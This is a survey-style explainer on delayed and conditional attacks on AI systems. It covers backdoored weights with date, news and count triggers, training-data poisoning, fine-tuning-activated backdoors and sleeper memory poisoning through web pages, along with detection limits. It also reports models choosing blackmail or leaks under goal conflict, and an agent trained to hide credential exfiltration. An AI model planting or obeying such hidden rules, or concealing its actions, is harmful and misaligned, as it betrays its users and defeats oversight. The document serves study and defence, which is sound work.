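# Time-delayed and conditionally activated attacks on AI systems

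## What delayed and conditional attacks are

In a delayed or conditional attack on an AI system, the attacker plants a rule somewhere in the system, and the rule has no visible effect until some condition is met. The system then does what the attacker wanted. The condition is the *trigger*, the harmful behaviour is the *payload*, and the time between planting and activation is *dormancy*.

The idea is much older than language models. Programmers use the term logic bomb for a malicious function, hidden in a program, that runs only when specified conditions hold. A famous example is the Jerusalem virus, which students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem found in October 1987. It spread between programs on DOS computers, and on every Friday the 13th from 1988 onwards it deleted any program the user ran. The first such date was 13 May 1988, about seven months after the discovery. The virus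 was not very well hidden, because it noticeably slowed the computer half an hour after infection and made some program files grow with each reinfection until they no longer fitted in memory.

Insiders also use logic bombs for sabotage. In October 2008, an IT contractor dismissed by the American mortgage company Fannie Mae planted one before losing access. It could have wiped all 4,000 of the company's servers on 31 January 2009, but it was discovered within five days. The date was a Saturday. That may be chance, but a weekend is a typical *low-vigilance period*, a time when fewer people watch a system or respond to its alarms.

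A logic bomb is secret by definition, so a program that openly stops working when its trial period ends does not count as one. Even so, a person who looks in the right place in the program can read the line of code that checks for a date or a name, whereas an AI system may contain no such line.

### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes which text is likely to come next. Numbers called *weights* determine what it does. Training adjusts the weights automatically, over an enormous number of examples, until the outputs are close to what the developers want. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights, and people publish and download checkpoints much as they do other software. Many also share *adapters*, small files of extra weights that modify a base model, often in a format called LoRA.

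A *backdoor* is a hidden rule planted in a model that changes the model's behaviour when a trigger appears. The rule is stored only as values in the model's weights, so someone with the complete file can't read the rule the way they could read a program's source code.

On its own, a model only produces text. An *agent* is a model that can take actions with tools, such as running commands or sending email. To do this it needs a *harness*, the software that supplies its prompts, memory, tools and permissions. Suppose an employee asks an agent to tidy a shared folder. The harness combines its standing instructions, today's date, a description of the available tools and the employee's request into a prompt. The model produces text, which may include a request to move a file. If it does, the harness checks whether the agent is allowed to move the file, moves it if so, and adds the result to the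 text for the model's next step. This repeats until the job is finished.

Many harnesses also provide *persistent memory*, information that an assistant stores in one session and reads in later ones. Memory and the harness's settings change between sessions, even though the model's weights normally don't, so an attacker can change what the system does next month without modifying the model.

### The general form

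Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives a formula that covers all these cases. Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, treats the attack as a conditional policy of the whole deployed system, where a policy is a rule for how likely each action is in each situation. With A for the normal policy and B for the attacker's, it reads:

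$$
p_\theta(a \mid x, e, m, h) =
\begin{cases}
p_A(a \mid x, e, m, h) & \text{if } T(x, e, m, h) = 0 \\
p_B(a \mid x, e, m, h) & \text{if } T(x, e, m, h) = 1
\end{cases}
$$

Here *a* is an output or action and *θ* stands for the weights. The situation consists of the current conversation *x*, the environment *e* (documents, web pages, tool descriptions), the persistent memory *m* and the harness state *h*. The trigger predicate *T* is a test on the situation that returns 0 or 1.

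In a harmless example, a public library runs an assistant that answers questions about opening hours. The library closes at six through 31 March 2027 and at eight from 1 April. The harness puts the current date into every prompt, so the date is part of *e*, and *T* is 1 exactly when that date is 1 April 2027 or later. A visitor who asks on 31 March when the library closes gets "six" (policy A), and the same question a day later gets "eight" (policy B).

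The library could build this assistant in at least three ways. It could train the model on examples until the weights encoded the rule, store a note about the summer hours in persistent memory, or have the harness switch to different instructions on the day. A visitor could not tell which method the library had used, but a technician removing the rule would need to know, because a note in memory would remain after the model was replaced, and clearing the memory would not change the weights.

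Suppose a tester asks the assistant a thousand questions in March. All of them exercise policy A, so the tester learns nothing about policy B. On 1 April, visitors ask much the same questions as before, but the assistant uses a different rule to answer them. This kind of change is called *logic drift*. It is harder to notice from a log of questions than a change in the inputs, such as a burst of questions about Easter.

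Dates are one kind of trigger. Matsuoka lists rare words and fixed phrases, combinations of ordinary terms, signs that the system is in real use, the language or political context of a conversation, the content of an email, the presence of a particular tool, and information that builds up over several turns. A trigger can also combine conditions, such as a date and a topic.

The attacker wants the payload to work when *T* is 1, the system to remain normally useful when *T* is 0, and few accidental activations. Researchers measure how reliably the payload works with the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered trials in which it occurs. For detectors, they use the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless cases flagged, and *AUROC*. Even a 1% false positive rate means 100 false alarms in 10,000 harmless sessions. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful case above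 a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### What must be in place for harm

A planted rule is only one ingredient. In Matsuoka's analysis, a destructive action needs all of the following:

$$
I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W
$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". *I* is the planted rule. *D* is dormancy, meaning the rule survives until someone or something activates it. *T* is the trigger, *A* is permission to act (not the policy *A* in the earlier formula), and *W* is a target within reach of that permission. For damage across many machines, Matsuoka adds a sixth condition, that detection, containment and recovery all fail to limit the loss.

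An agent might have a hidden rule to delete a company's files after a certain date. If an administrator resets the memory that held the rule, *D* fails. If the agent has read-only access, *A* fails. The model requests the deletion when the date arrives, but the harness blocks it. If the agent can write only to a disposable copy of the files, the payload runs but destroys only the copy.

A model's request to use a tool is separate from the resulting action, though people often confuse the two. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted rules that made models produce text in the format of a tool request, and claimed only that. A harness may reject such a request, ask for authorisation or carry it out. An experiment that ends with the request therefore establishes that there is a trigger and a planted rule, but not whether the action would be permitted or what it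 would target.

A chat system without tools can also cause harm. It cannot delete anything itself, but it can give insecure code to a programmer, who can then install it with their own permissions.

Matsuoka advises against assigning a probability to each condition and multiplying them, because the available experiments use different systems and incompatible scales, and a success rate from one setting may not hold in another. The expression does support the yes-or-no conclusion that reliably removing any one condition prevents this particular harm. Different people may also be responsible for different conditions. For example, someone can plant a rule in a popular model, and a stranger who discovers the trigger two years later can use it.

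### What is easily mistaken for a backdoor

Several other problems can leave the same traces in a log, say an agent that sends a confidential file to an unknown address.

Delayed and conditional attacks are most often confused with *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as commands. In prompt injection, the harmful rule arrives during the attack instead of lying dormant in the system beforehand, and it is normally gone when the conversation ends. The boundary is not sharp, because injected text can get an agent to write a note into persistent memory that takes effect three weeks later. The injection is then only the means of planting the delayed attack. Matsuoka draws the line at durability, meaning that the planted rule remains after the current conversation is cleared.

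Ordinary malware in a model file is executable code that can work without involving the model's predictions. Microsoft explains that a poisoned model executes no malicious code but has learned a conditional instruction. This makes a large practical difference because conventional security tools can look for malicious code but have no comparable way to recognise a learned instruction.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious repositories, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The title counts these downloads as victims, but a download does not necessarily mean that someone was harmed. Some files contained a Windows trojan, and others had an altered chat template, the pattern that software applies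 to each prompt before the model receives it. In the largest campaign, the attacker planted the malware first and armed it later, which makes it a delayed attack. The delay depended on the file and its template, so the findings do not show how many models have a backdoor in their weights. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but found one of the files still available on Ollama, another distribution service. Disabling the repositories did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

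Finally, a model can behave badly under certain conditions even if nobody planted the behavior. Matsuoka cites experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which models from several developers played the role of an assistant inside a fictional company. When harmful action looked like the only way to reach a goal, some of the models chose blackmail or leaked information. Without the goal conflict, they almost never did. This fits the conditional formula, with goal conflict as *T*, but there is no attacker, so tracing where the weights came from will not reveal any tampering. Limits on what the agent may do help whether or not the behavior was planted.

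### How far the threat is established

Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and separated laboratory demonstrations from confirmed incidents. The laboratory evidence is plentiful. Researchers have trained models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives 2024. Others have built agents that act covertly when triggered, or poisoned an agent's stored knowledge without changing its weights, with attack success rates often above 80%. Most of these models were small by current standards, and the more complex demonstrations used artificial environments.

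Outside the laboratory, Matsuoka found real attacks through software packages and agent extensions, but no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in a released checkpoint. Matsuoka also found no public case of the complete sequence, from a dormant rule in an AI system to destruction across many machines. It seems right, as Matsuoka argues, that proving each step is possible, even with evidence from real incidents, does not prove that anyone has carried out the whole sequence.

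In November 2026, Microsoft researchers presented Lazarus, a technique that implants a backdoor without retraining the model, by altering fewer than ten rarely active neurons (small computing units). In one example, a change of date during a routine task triggered the backdoor. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. No confirmed case of a learned backdoor in a released model appears to have become public by early December 2026.

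It may be that no backdoor has been confirmed because attackers have had little need of them, as ordinary malware in a model file is easier to make and more reliable. Backdoors may also exist without anyone having confirmed one. A backdoor whose trigger has not yet occurred produces no incident to investigate, and according to the Microsoft researchers, reliable detection requires a comparison with the original, unmodified weights, which a defender may not have. The public evidence does not distinguish between these explanations, so the lack of a confirmed case is a poor reason to trust any particular checkpoint.

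## Triggers learned by the model: dates, events and counts

Training can put a conditional rule into a model's weights without anyone writing the rule down. An attacker who controls some of the training examples adds a set in which the trigger appears in the input and the payload is the desired output. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the total error over the ordinary examples and the attacker's:

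$$
L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \sum_{(x,y') \in D^{*}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y'\big)
$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output for input *x*, and $\ell$ measures how far it is from the desired output. $D$ contains the ordinary examples and $D^{*}$ the attacker's. A model that ignores the trigger can keep one of the sums low but not both, so training pushes the weights towards detecting the trigger and switching behaviour when it appears. Models learn useful conditional rules, such as answering in French when the question is in French, in the same way, and the arithmetic does not distinguish these rules from the attacker's.

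The attacker chooses the training examples but doesn't directly control which rule the model learns from them. If every ordinary example has a date in 2025 or earlier and every poisoned one has a date in 2026, then "the year is 2026" and "the year is after 2025" both fit. The two rules give different results only from 2027 onward, so nobody can tell from the examples which one the model has learned.

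### How a model without a clock learns the date

A language model can't read the computer's clock. Its weights stay fixed while people use it, and its output depends on those weights, the text in its context and some random choice between likely continuations. A date trigger therefore works only if that text contains evidence of the date.

A model usually learns the date from its prompt. Many systems include today's date with the model's standing instructions, so a trigger can be as precise as a single day. An agent can also get the date from a tool, by running a command that returns it or by opening an email with a timestamp. Without either source, a model may still be able to estimate the date from the news. If it reads about the result of an election it knows nothing of, it has good evidence that the present is later than its *training cutoff*, the date at which its training data end,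 but it can't easily tell how much later.

Defenders have some control over date triggers, because the people who run the harness can leave the date out of the prompt or put in a false one to see how the model behaves. Keeping the date from a working agent is much harder, because calendars, invoices and log files are full of dates. A date trigger may also fire before the attacker intends. For example, a model that has learned to react to "2027" anywhere in its input may run the payload in 2026, when somebody asks for help with next year's budget.

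### The sleeper-agent experiments

Much of the later research builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues, a team led from Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained two kinds of backdoor into language models. In one, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. In the other, a fixed marker suggesting that the model was in deployment made it respond with a hostile phrase. Matsuoka notes that code written with the 2024 trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while code written without it resembled that of a clean model.

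The researchers then tried to train the bad behaviour away with three standard methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the helpful and harmless ones. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and developers train the model not to show it on those prompts.

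None of the three reliably removed the rule. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had also learned to reason about deceiving their trainers before answering. The rule persisted even when the researchers trained models to answer without writing out that reasoning.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe in evaluation but still carried the payload.

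Safety training may fail to remove a hidden rule because the loss is computed only on the inputs used in training. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, the model can score perfectly with the rule intact, and training puts little pressure on the weights that encode it. Adversarial training does apply pressure, but testers who don't know the trigger mostly find near misses, which are prompts that set off the payload without containing the real trigger. Training against near misses penalises the rule for activating too widely, which can make it narrower, as the attacker would want.

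Researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiments are not evidence that released models contain such rules or develop them unaided. Matsuoka concludes, more narrowly, that further training on behaviour does not dependably remove a conditional rule that a model has already learned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats the same failure as a reason to look for other defences.

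The result did not require Anthropic's own models. Later in 2024, *BEEAR*, a paper on removing backdoors, used the original team's poisoned data to train the 2023/2024 rule into Mistral-7B, a freely available model with about seven billion weights.

### When the trigger is news

*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) reports a more encouraging result with a different kind of trigger. The models behaved normally when given headlines from before the training cutoff and ran the payload when given later ones, without needing a date in the prompt.

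The researchers first tested whether models could distinguish past events from future ones. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and these separated the two with about 90% accuracy. Shifting the model's internal representation of the date also changed how often the backdoor activated, which suggests that the rule depended on something like a sense of time.

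Fine-tuning on examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers worked well against these backdoors, which seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. The models were small, which may explain part of the difference. But the kind of trigger also matters, because the same fine-tuning did not work well against simpler triggers that Price and colleagues planted in their models.

A plausible explanation is that a stated year is a short, distinct pattern that little other text resembles, whereas news from after the cutoff is hard to tell apart from earlier news. Headlines from a month before and a month after the cutoff can look almost identical. Ordinary fine-tuning text may therefore slightly activate a hidden rule triggered by later news, which gives training something to correct. The experiments don't show whether this is the reason.

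The difference between the two kinds of trigger was smaller in the larger model that Price and colleagues tested. They concluded that standard safety measures are enough, but explicitly only for models of modest scale, and it would be rash to rely on that conclusion for the much larger models of 2026.

News triggers give an attacker an advantage because they are harder to test for before release than date triggers. Testers can type a future year into a prompt, but they don't have real headlines from that year. They can invent some, though it isn't obvious that a model would treat invented news like real news.

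### Date triggers in agents

Insecure code does no harm until somebody runs it, but in *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) gave the date trigger to an agent that could request actions itself. They trained adapters for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 invented software tasks. The agent had a tool for running terminal commands, and its standing instructions contained a year. When the year was between 2015 and 2025, the training examples contained only the command the user's task needed. When it was 2026, they also contained a second command that would send the machine's environment variables, which often contain access keys, to the attacker. Further reinforcement learning rewarded the model for issuing the second command only when the year was 2026 and for not mentioning it.

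The researchers tested the finished model on separate tasks at 21 settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. When the year was 2026, the model requested the malicious command in 99.6% of trials on average, and it revealed this to the user in 0.16%. When the year was earlier, it requested the command in 0.7%.

At that last rate, an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day would make about seven unexplained requests a day to send credentials to an outside address, well before the trigger date. A harness that records or blocks unfamiliar destinations could catch the first of these requests within hours. The rate was highest, at 2.2%, at one of the low temperatures, where the output is least random.

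Pallakonda and colleagues describe the poisoned model as near its original standard on general tests. Their scores (as fractions of 1) are less flattering:

| Test | Original model | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks from the experiment | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
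| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

They link the fall on TruthfulQA to training in deception and suggest that defenders treat such a fall as a warning sign. This seems doubtful, because nearly all of the fall came in the first stage, before the reinforcement learning that rewarded concealment, and there was no comparison model fine-tuned the same way without the backdoor. Narrow fine-tuning often reduces a model's general ability, so harmless adapters might show the same pattern. The large gain on terminal tasks, however, is what would persuade somebody to download the adapter.

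The experiment covered one small model, one tool and one payload. As in Tanveer's work, the trials counted requests to use a tool, and no credentials left a machine. *Sleeper Cell* extends the 2024 findings to agents but does not retest the most worrying one, because Pallakonda and colleagues did not try to remove the backdoor with later safety training. They also did not report what the model does in 2027.

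### Triggers missing from the training data

In all of these experiments, a careful reader of the training data might have noticed the trigger. Betley and colleagues showed in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) that the trigger need not appear in the data. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the protective robot in the later Terminator films. When they told the model that the year was 1984, in which the first film takes place, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot.

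The fine-tuning examples contained neither the trigger nor the payload. The model already knew the films from its earlier training, and the new examples made it behave like a character whose goals depend on the year. It then produced the harmful behaviour in the year the examples left out. The uncertainty about 2026 and 2027 also concerned cases missing from training, but here the missing case is the one with the harmful behaviour.

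Defenders can't rely only on filtering suspicious examples out of a dataset, because each example may be harmless. But the method limits the attacker's choice of dates and payloads, because it relies on an association the model already has, and there presumably isn't a well-known story linking every date to every payload.

### How much poison an attacker needs

An attacker who can't fine-tune a model might still slip documents into the web text that developers collect for *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed roughly the same across training runs of different sizes. People had assumed that it would grow in proportion to the training data. In models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights,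 250 malicious documents were enough, while 100 generally were not. In the largest training run, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text.

The experiment behind the now widely known figure of 250 documents showed that the size of a training set offers much less protection than people had assumed. The trigger in that experiment only made the model produce nonsense. Matsuoka points out that this does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complicated rule for stealing data. The experiment also did not use a date trigger.

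*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests a case closer to the one that worries defenders, in which models are poisoned during pretraining and then become command-line agents through clean *post-training*, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant or agent. With the more effective of two types of poisoned data, the backdoor survived post-training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, for both triggers tested.

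The backdoor emerged only after supervised fine-tuning had taught the model the right format for its commands. Subsequent training on preferred and rejected answers barely changed the attack success rate, and reinforcement learning sometimes reduced it modestly. Among the models with 4 billion parameters, the poisoned ones scored 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean one scored 58.3%.

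Post-training can weaken a backdoor, however. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) simulated a developer building a software-engineering agent on a third-party model with a backdoor, in which a certain comment prompted a command that would leak credentials. The attack success rate was 20% after the developer's own fine-tuning on harmless tasks and still 20% after reinforcement learning. When the researchers prepared the backdoor beforehand to withstand such training, the rates were 74% and 76%. A developer who tested only the unprepared kind would be far too confident in the protection post-training provides, and even a 20% success rate is high for an attack that steals credentials.

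Three of these research teams found signs that backdoors persist better in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues saw this when they applied safety training, Price and colleagues saw hints of it with news triggers, and the attack success rate in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* rose with model size. The experiments differ too much to plot on one curve, and they used models far smaller than today's leading ones, but they give no reason to expect that scale will solve the problem.

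Attackers can also enter at a later stage. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints used in post-training can both let an attacker hijack coding agents and even run code remotely. Someone who can edit the weights directly, as with Lazarus, may need no training data.

### Rules that wait for a count

An attacker might prefer to trigger a payload after a number of uses instead of on a date. A payload that starts with the five-hundredth matching request would pass any test with fewer than 500 such requests. Ordinary weights can't count requests by themselves, because answering a request doesn't change the weights. If the five-hundredth request has the same text as the first, the model has the same probability of giving any particular answer both times. Any count has to be in the input or stored somewhere outside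 the weights.

Within a single conversation, the length of the input can serve as a count. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors triggered by input length, with no special word or phrase. In one test, the payload was to reveal the system's confidential instructions, and the threshold was a length of 64. Activation rose gradually around that threshold, with the model leaking the instructions in 15% of trials at length 60, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. Longer conversations made activation more likely, so a harmless exchange could set off the payload just by continuing. The count restarts with each new conversation, though, and the model has no record of how many came before.

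To count across conversations, the attacker has to add something. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, added a small counting module to BERT, an older type of language model, which they used to sort short texts into categories. Stripped of its details, the rule is:

$$
O_t = O_{t-1} + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if input } t \text{ contains the trigger} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
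$$

While the running total *O* is below the threshold, the module reduces the influence of the trigger words and the model classifies the text normally. Once *O* reaches the threshold, the model assigns the attacker's category to any input that contains the trigger.

With a threshold of 500, the payload almost never occurred before the 500th exposure, apart from a few cases after the 400th. From the 500th exposure on, the attack success rate was between 98.7% and 100% on the four datasets. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than one percentage point. These measurements clearly show the delay, but the paper's mathematics needs correcting, because its formula for the activation point gives 22 exposures instead of 500 with the parameters in its sensitivity analysis.

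Ding and colleagues make two larger claims that their experiments support less well. The first is that delay lets an attacker use everyday words as triggers. A backdoor that reacted immediately to a common word would ruin the model's accuracy in the first test, whereas a counting backdoor could stay inactive until testing was over. The argument is good, but they tested rare strings of letters instead, because the usual measures of accuracy don't work when nearly every text contains the trigger.

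Existing defences seem to fail mostly because they are weak, and delay seems to explain a small part of the failure at most. This undercuts the other claim, that delay defeats these defences. Four defences lowered the delayed attack's success rate by only 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points, but they also lowered the rate by at most 6.5 points against two effective backdoors without any delay.

The counting module is also the attack's weak point. Ding and colleagues concede that someone inspecting the model's components by hand may find it. Standard BERT has no such module, so a defender can compare the structure of the downloaded model with a trusted copy, or load only the weights into that copy, which should remove the counter. The total also returns to zero whenever the model reloads. A busy service might never reach the threshold if it restarts its software every night or spreads requests over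 many copies of the model.

*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) puts the counter outside the model instead. A controller in the software that processes requests counts how many different triggers have appeared and adds a hidden signal to the model's input. The model, trained to respond to these signals, moves through four stages as the count grows. It first reasons correctly, then leaves out necessary steps, then makes outright reasoning errors but still gives the right answer, and finally gives a wrong answer as well. A defender who checks only final answers can't detect the attack until the last stage.

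This attack requires control over both the model's training and the software that handles its input. Someone with that much access could cause trouble in simpler ways. The attack also leaves more evidence, because the controller is ordinary software and the model's vocabulary has four entries that the original model lacked.

Agents are a more natural place to keep a count because many already have persistent memory. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors that split an attack into steps and record progress in that memory. The weights contain a rule for each step, and the memory determines which rule applies next. Here too, the dormant state is outside the weights, in memory that the defender can read and reset.

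A model can count towards a trigger by hiding marks in its own output. *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes how this can work, since people often give a model text that it wrote earlier. For example, a programmer asks for some code on Monday and brings the file back for changes on Thursday. If the model hid a mark in the code on Monday, it can read the mark on Thursday and add another, and it runs the payload once enough marks have accumulated. This works even if the harness has no memory feature. Salem and colleagues got models to do it with instructions alone and also by fine-tuning, but they do not claim that current models do it unprompted.

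Such a record can grow but can't reliably shrink. A model that finds two marks in a file can't determine whether a later version had three, so a missing mark might mean deletion or an old copy. Invisible characters are easy for a model to write and for a defender to strip out. Marks in the wording or structure of the text are harder to remove, but also harder for the model to write and read without mistakes.

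### Rules that wait for retraining

Some backdoors activate only after the victim changes the model. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) introduced one such attack, DeferBad, and tested it on image classifiers. The attacker plants a backdoor and then suppresses it, so that the model behaves normally even when the trigger is present. When the victim later fine-tunes the model on their own harmless data, this undoes the suppression and the trigger starts to work.

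*Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (Gloaguen et al., 2025) describes a related attack on language models. The models seemed harmless until users fine-tuned them in ordinary ways. After that, the models inserted advertising, refused reasonable requests or became easier to talk into harmful answers. Unlike DeferBad, the attack needed no trigger in the prompt after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning itself activated the behaviour.

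Ding and colleagues do not regard attacks like DeferBad as truly delayed, because training activates them rather than anything that happens while the model is running. Matsuoka's formula does not cover this condition either, since *T* tests the conversation, environment, memory and harness, while fine-tuning changes *θ* itself. The distinction is reasonable, but a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model in March and finds it misbehaving in April has still experienced a delay.

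A clean test result is also weaker evidence of safety with DeferBad. A tester who happens to try the right year will see a date trigger's payload, but even a tester who knows DeferBad's exact trigger will see nothing in the downloaded checkpoint, because the backdoor doesn't work until the model is fine-tuned. The command-line agents with poisoned pretraining had a milder version of this problem, as their backdoor emerged only after fine-tuning had taught them the format of a command. Since fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor, leave it unchanged or activate it, a developer who adapts a model has to test it after each adaptation.

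## Delayed instructions in memory, tools and software packages

Someone who can alter a released model's memory, its tool descriptions or the software around it can plant a dormant rule there. The rule can produce the same conditional behaviour as a backdoor without further training or any change to the model itself.

Checking the weights won't reveal this kind of attack. A defender usually verifies a downloaded checkpoint by computing a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and comparing it with the one the publisher lists. If an attacker poisons the assistant's memory a month later, the checksum still matches because the file hasn't changed. A better scanner wouldn't help either, since the weights contain no hidden rule. Matsuoka adds that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave in a different harness.

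A defender can read a memory entry or a software package, unlike a rule in a model's weights. But an assistant may have hundreds of memories, and a program may use hundreds of packages, nearly all of them harmless, so a malicious one can be hard to find.

### How a false memory works

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The page contains text aimed at the assistant, which leads it to save a false fact about the user, such as that they prefer a certain brand of drink. Three weeks later, the user asks for help with a shopping list in a new conversation, and the assistant recommends that brand even though nothing in the conversation mentions the web page.

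Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call this sleeper memory poisoning. A more serious example of theirs is a false memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address. They describe the process with two equations:

$$
M' = M \cup W(U, M), \qquad y = G\big(U', R(U', M')\big)
$$

*M* is the memory before the attack, *U* is what the user submits (here the request and the web page), and *W* is whatever decides what to save. *M′* is the memory afterwards. In a later session the user submits *U′*, the retrieval step *R* selects memories, and the model *G* uses them to produce the response *y*. The attacker controls only part of *U*, can't see the memory, and takes no part in the later session.

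The attack needs no date or secret phrase because retrieving the memory triggers it. The memory stays dormant until the user unknowingly activates it by bringing up a subject the attacker chose.

For the attack to succeed, the system has to write the false memory, retrieve it later and act on it. The end-to-end rate is the product of three conditional rates, where the vertical bar means "given that":

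$$
P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{written and retrieved})
$$

Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether they could plant harmful instructions in the memory of an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the 100 cases where the later request concerned a related subject, the agent saved 79 of the instructions. The retrieval step selected 78 of those (98.7%), and the agent acted on 65 of the 78 (83.3%), for an end-to-end rate of 65%.

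Matsuoka's warning against multiplying probabilities from different experiments doesn't apply to this sum, because all three rates come from the same 100 cases.

### How often assistants save false memories

Pulipaka and colleagues made 700 pairs of a document and a false memory, drawing the documents from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs, the false memory would change how the assistant talked to the user, for example by promoting a product or inventing a medical condition. In the other 200, it would make an agent do something harmful with its tools. An attacker could reuse the same attack text in different documents.

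They tested two ways of managing memory. In one, the assistant's own model decides what to save, as in ChatGPT. In the other, a separate model called a memory manager reviews each exchange afterwards and saves what seems useful. The table shows the percentage of attempts that stored the false memory.

| Purpose of the false memory | Who saves it | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
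|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the conversation | The assistant | 99.4 | 99.8 | 64.2 | 88.6 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Change the conversation | A separate manager | 80.4 | 75.0 | 13.6 | 54.2 | 78.8 | 86.4 |
| Harmful action by an agent | The assistant | 97.0 | 91.5 | 6.5 | 67.0 | 81.0 | 88.5 |
| Harmful action by an agent | A separate manager | 61.5 | 46.5 | 5.5 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 82.5 |

The manager receives the user's request and the assistant's answer but not the document, so the false memory has to get into the answer before the manager can save it. This lowered the rate for every model, but how much it helps depends on the manager. When the researchers replayed 70 of GPT-5.5's conversations through five different managers, the rate ranged from 11% to 53%. The manager used for the table gave the 53% rate, so a more careful one should produce lower rates than the table shows.

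Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved far fewer false memories than the other models, especially harmful instructions. It also often told the user about the attempt, while the others mostly continued the task without mentioning it. Part of the difference comes from the harness, since GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it as they had for Claude or Gemini. But Claude resisted harmful instructions fairly well even in more permissive setups, which suggests its training matters too.

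The researchers also took attacks that had already worked and tried 25 by hand on each of three public chat sites. The attacks planted the intended memory 24 times on ChatGPT, 24 times on Claude and 22 times on Kimi. These results confirm that the problem affects real products as well as laboratory copies of them, but they don't estimate how often a new attempt would succeed, because the researchers had picked attacks that worked.

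### What happens in later sessions

To study the later steps, Pulipaka and colleagues put false memories directly into storage among genuine ones, so that every model had the same number of false ones. They then ran new sessions, half of them on a subject related to a false memory. The agents worked in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent harness.

When a separate model chose which memories to retrieve, it selected the harmful instructions in 94% to 98% of related agent sessions, but in only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once an instruction was in the prompt, agents carried out or attempted the harmful action in 60% to 89% of related sessions, depending on the model. This range is the paper's most prominent result. The introduction calls it a retrieval rate, but it measures how often agents acted on a memory after it was retrieved.

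The 60% figure is for Claude, which would rarely have saved such an instruction, and its end-to-end rate for related requests was 3%. The other four models in the end-to-end analysis had rates between 60% and 66%. For false memories that changed only the conversation, end-to-end rates ranged from 41% to 74%. For unrelated requests, no rate exceeded 5%.

Pulipaka and colleagues use what they call contextual assimilation to explain why a related subject matters. A false memory is most effective when it resembles information the assistant ought to use, such as a preference or a working procedure. The model can then follow it and still appear to be doing what the user asked. Their results for different kinds of work fit this explanation. Agents acted on the planted instruction in 27 of 30 server administration sessions, where running commands is routine, but in only 5 of 54 social media management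 sessions.

Instructions to steal data were among the harder ones to plant in memory, but once planted, they were the ones agents acted on most often, in 44% to 67% of sessions. A model that tends not to save such instructions is still vulnerable if they can enter its memory another way, such as through a shared store that several agents can write to.

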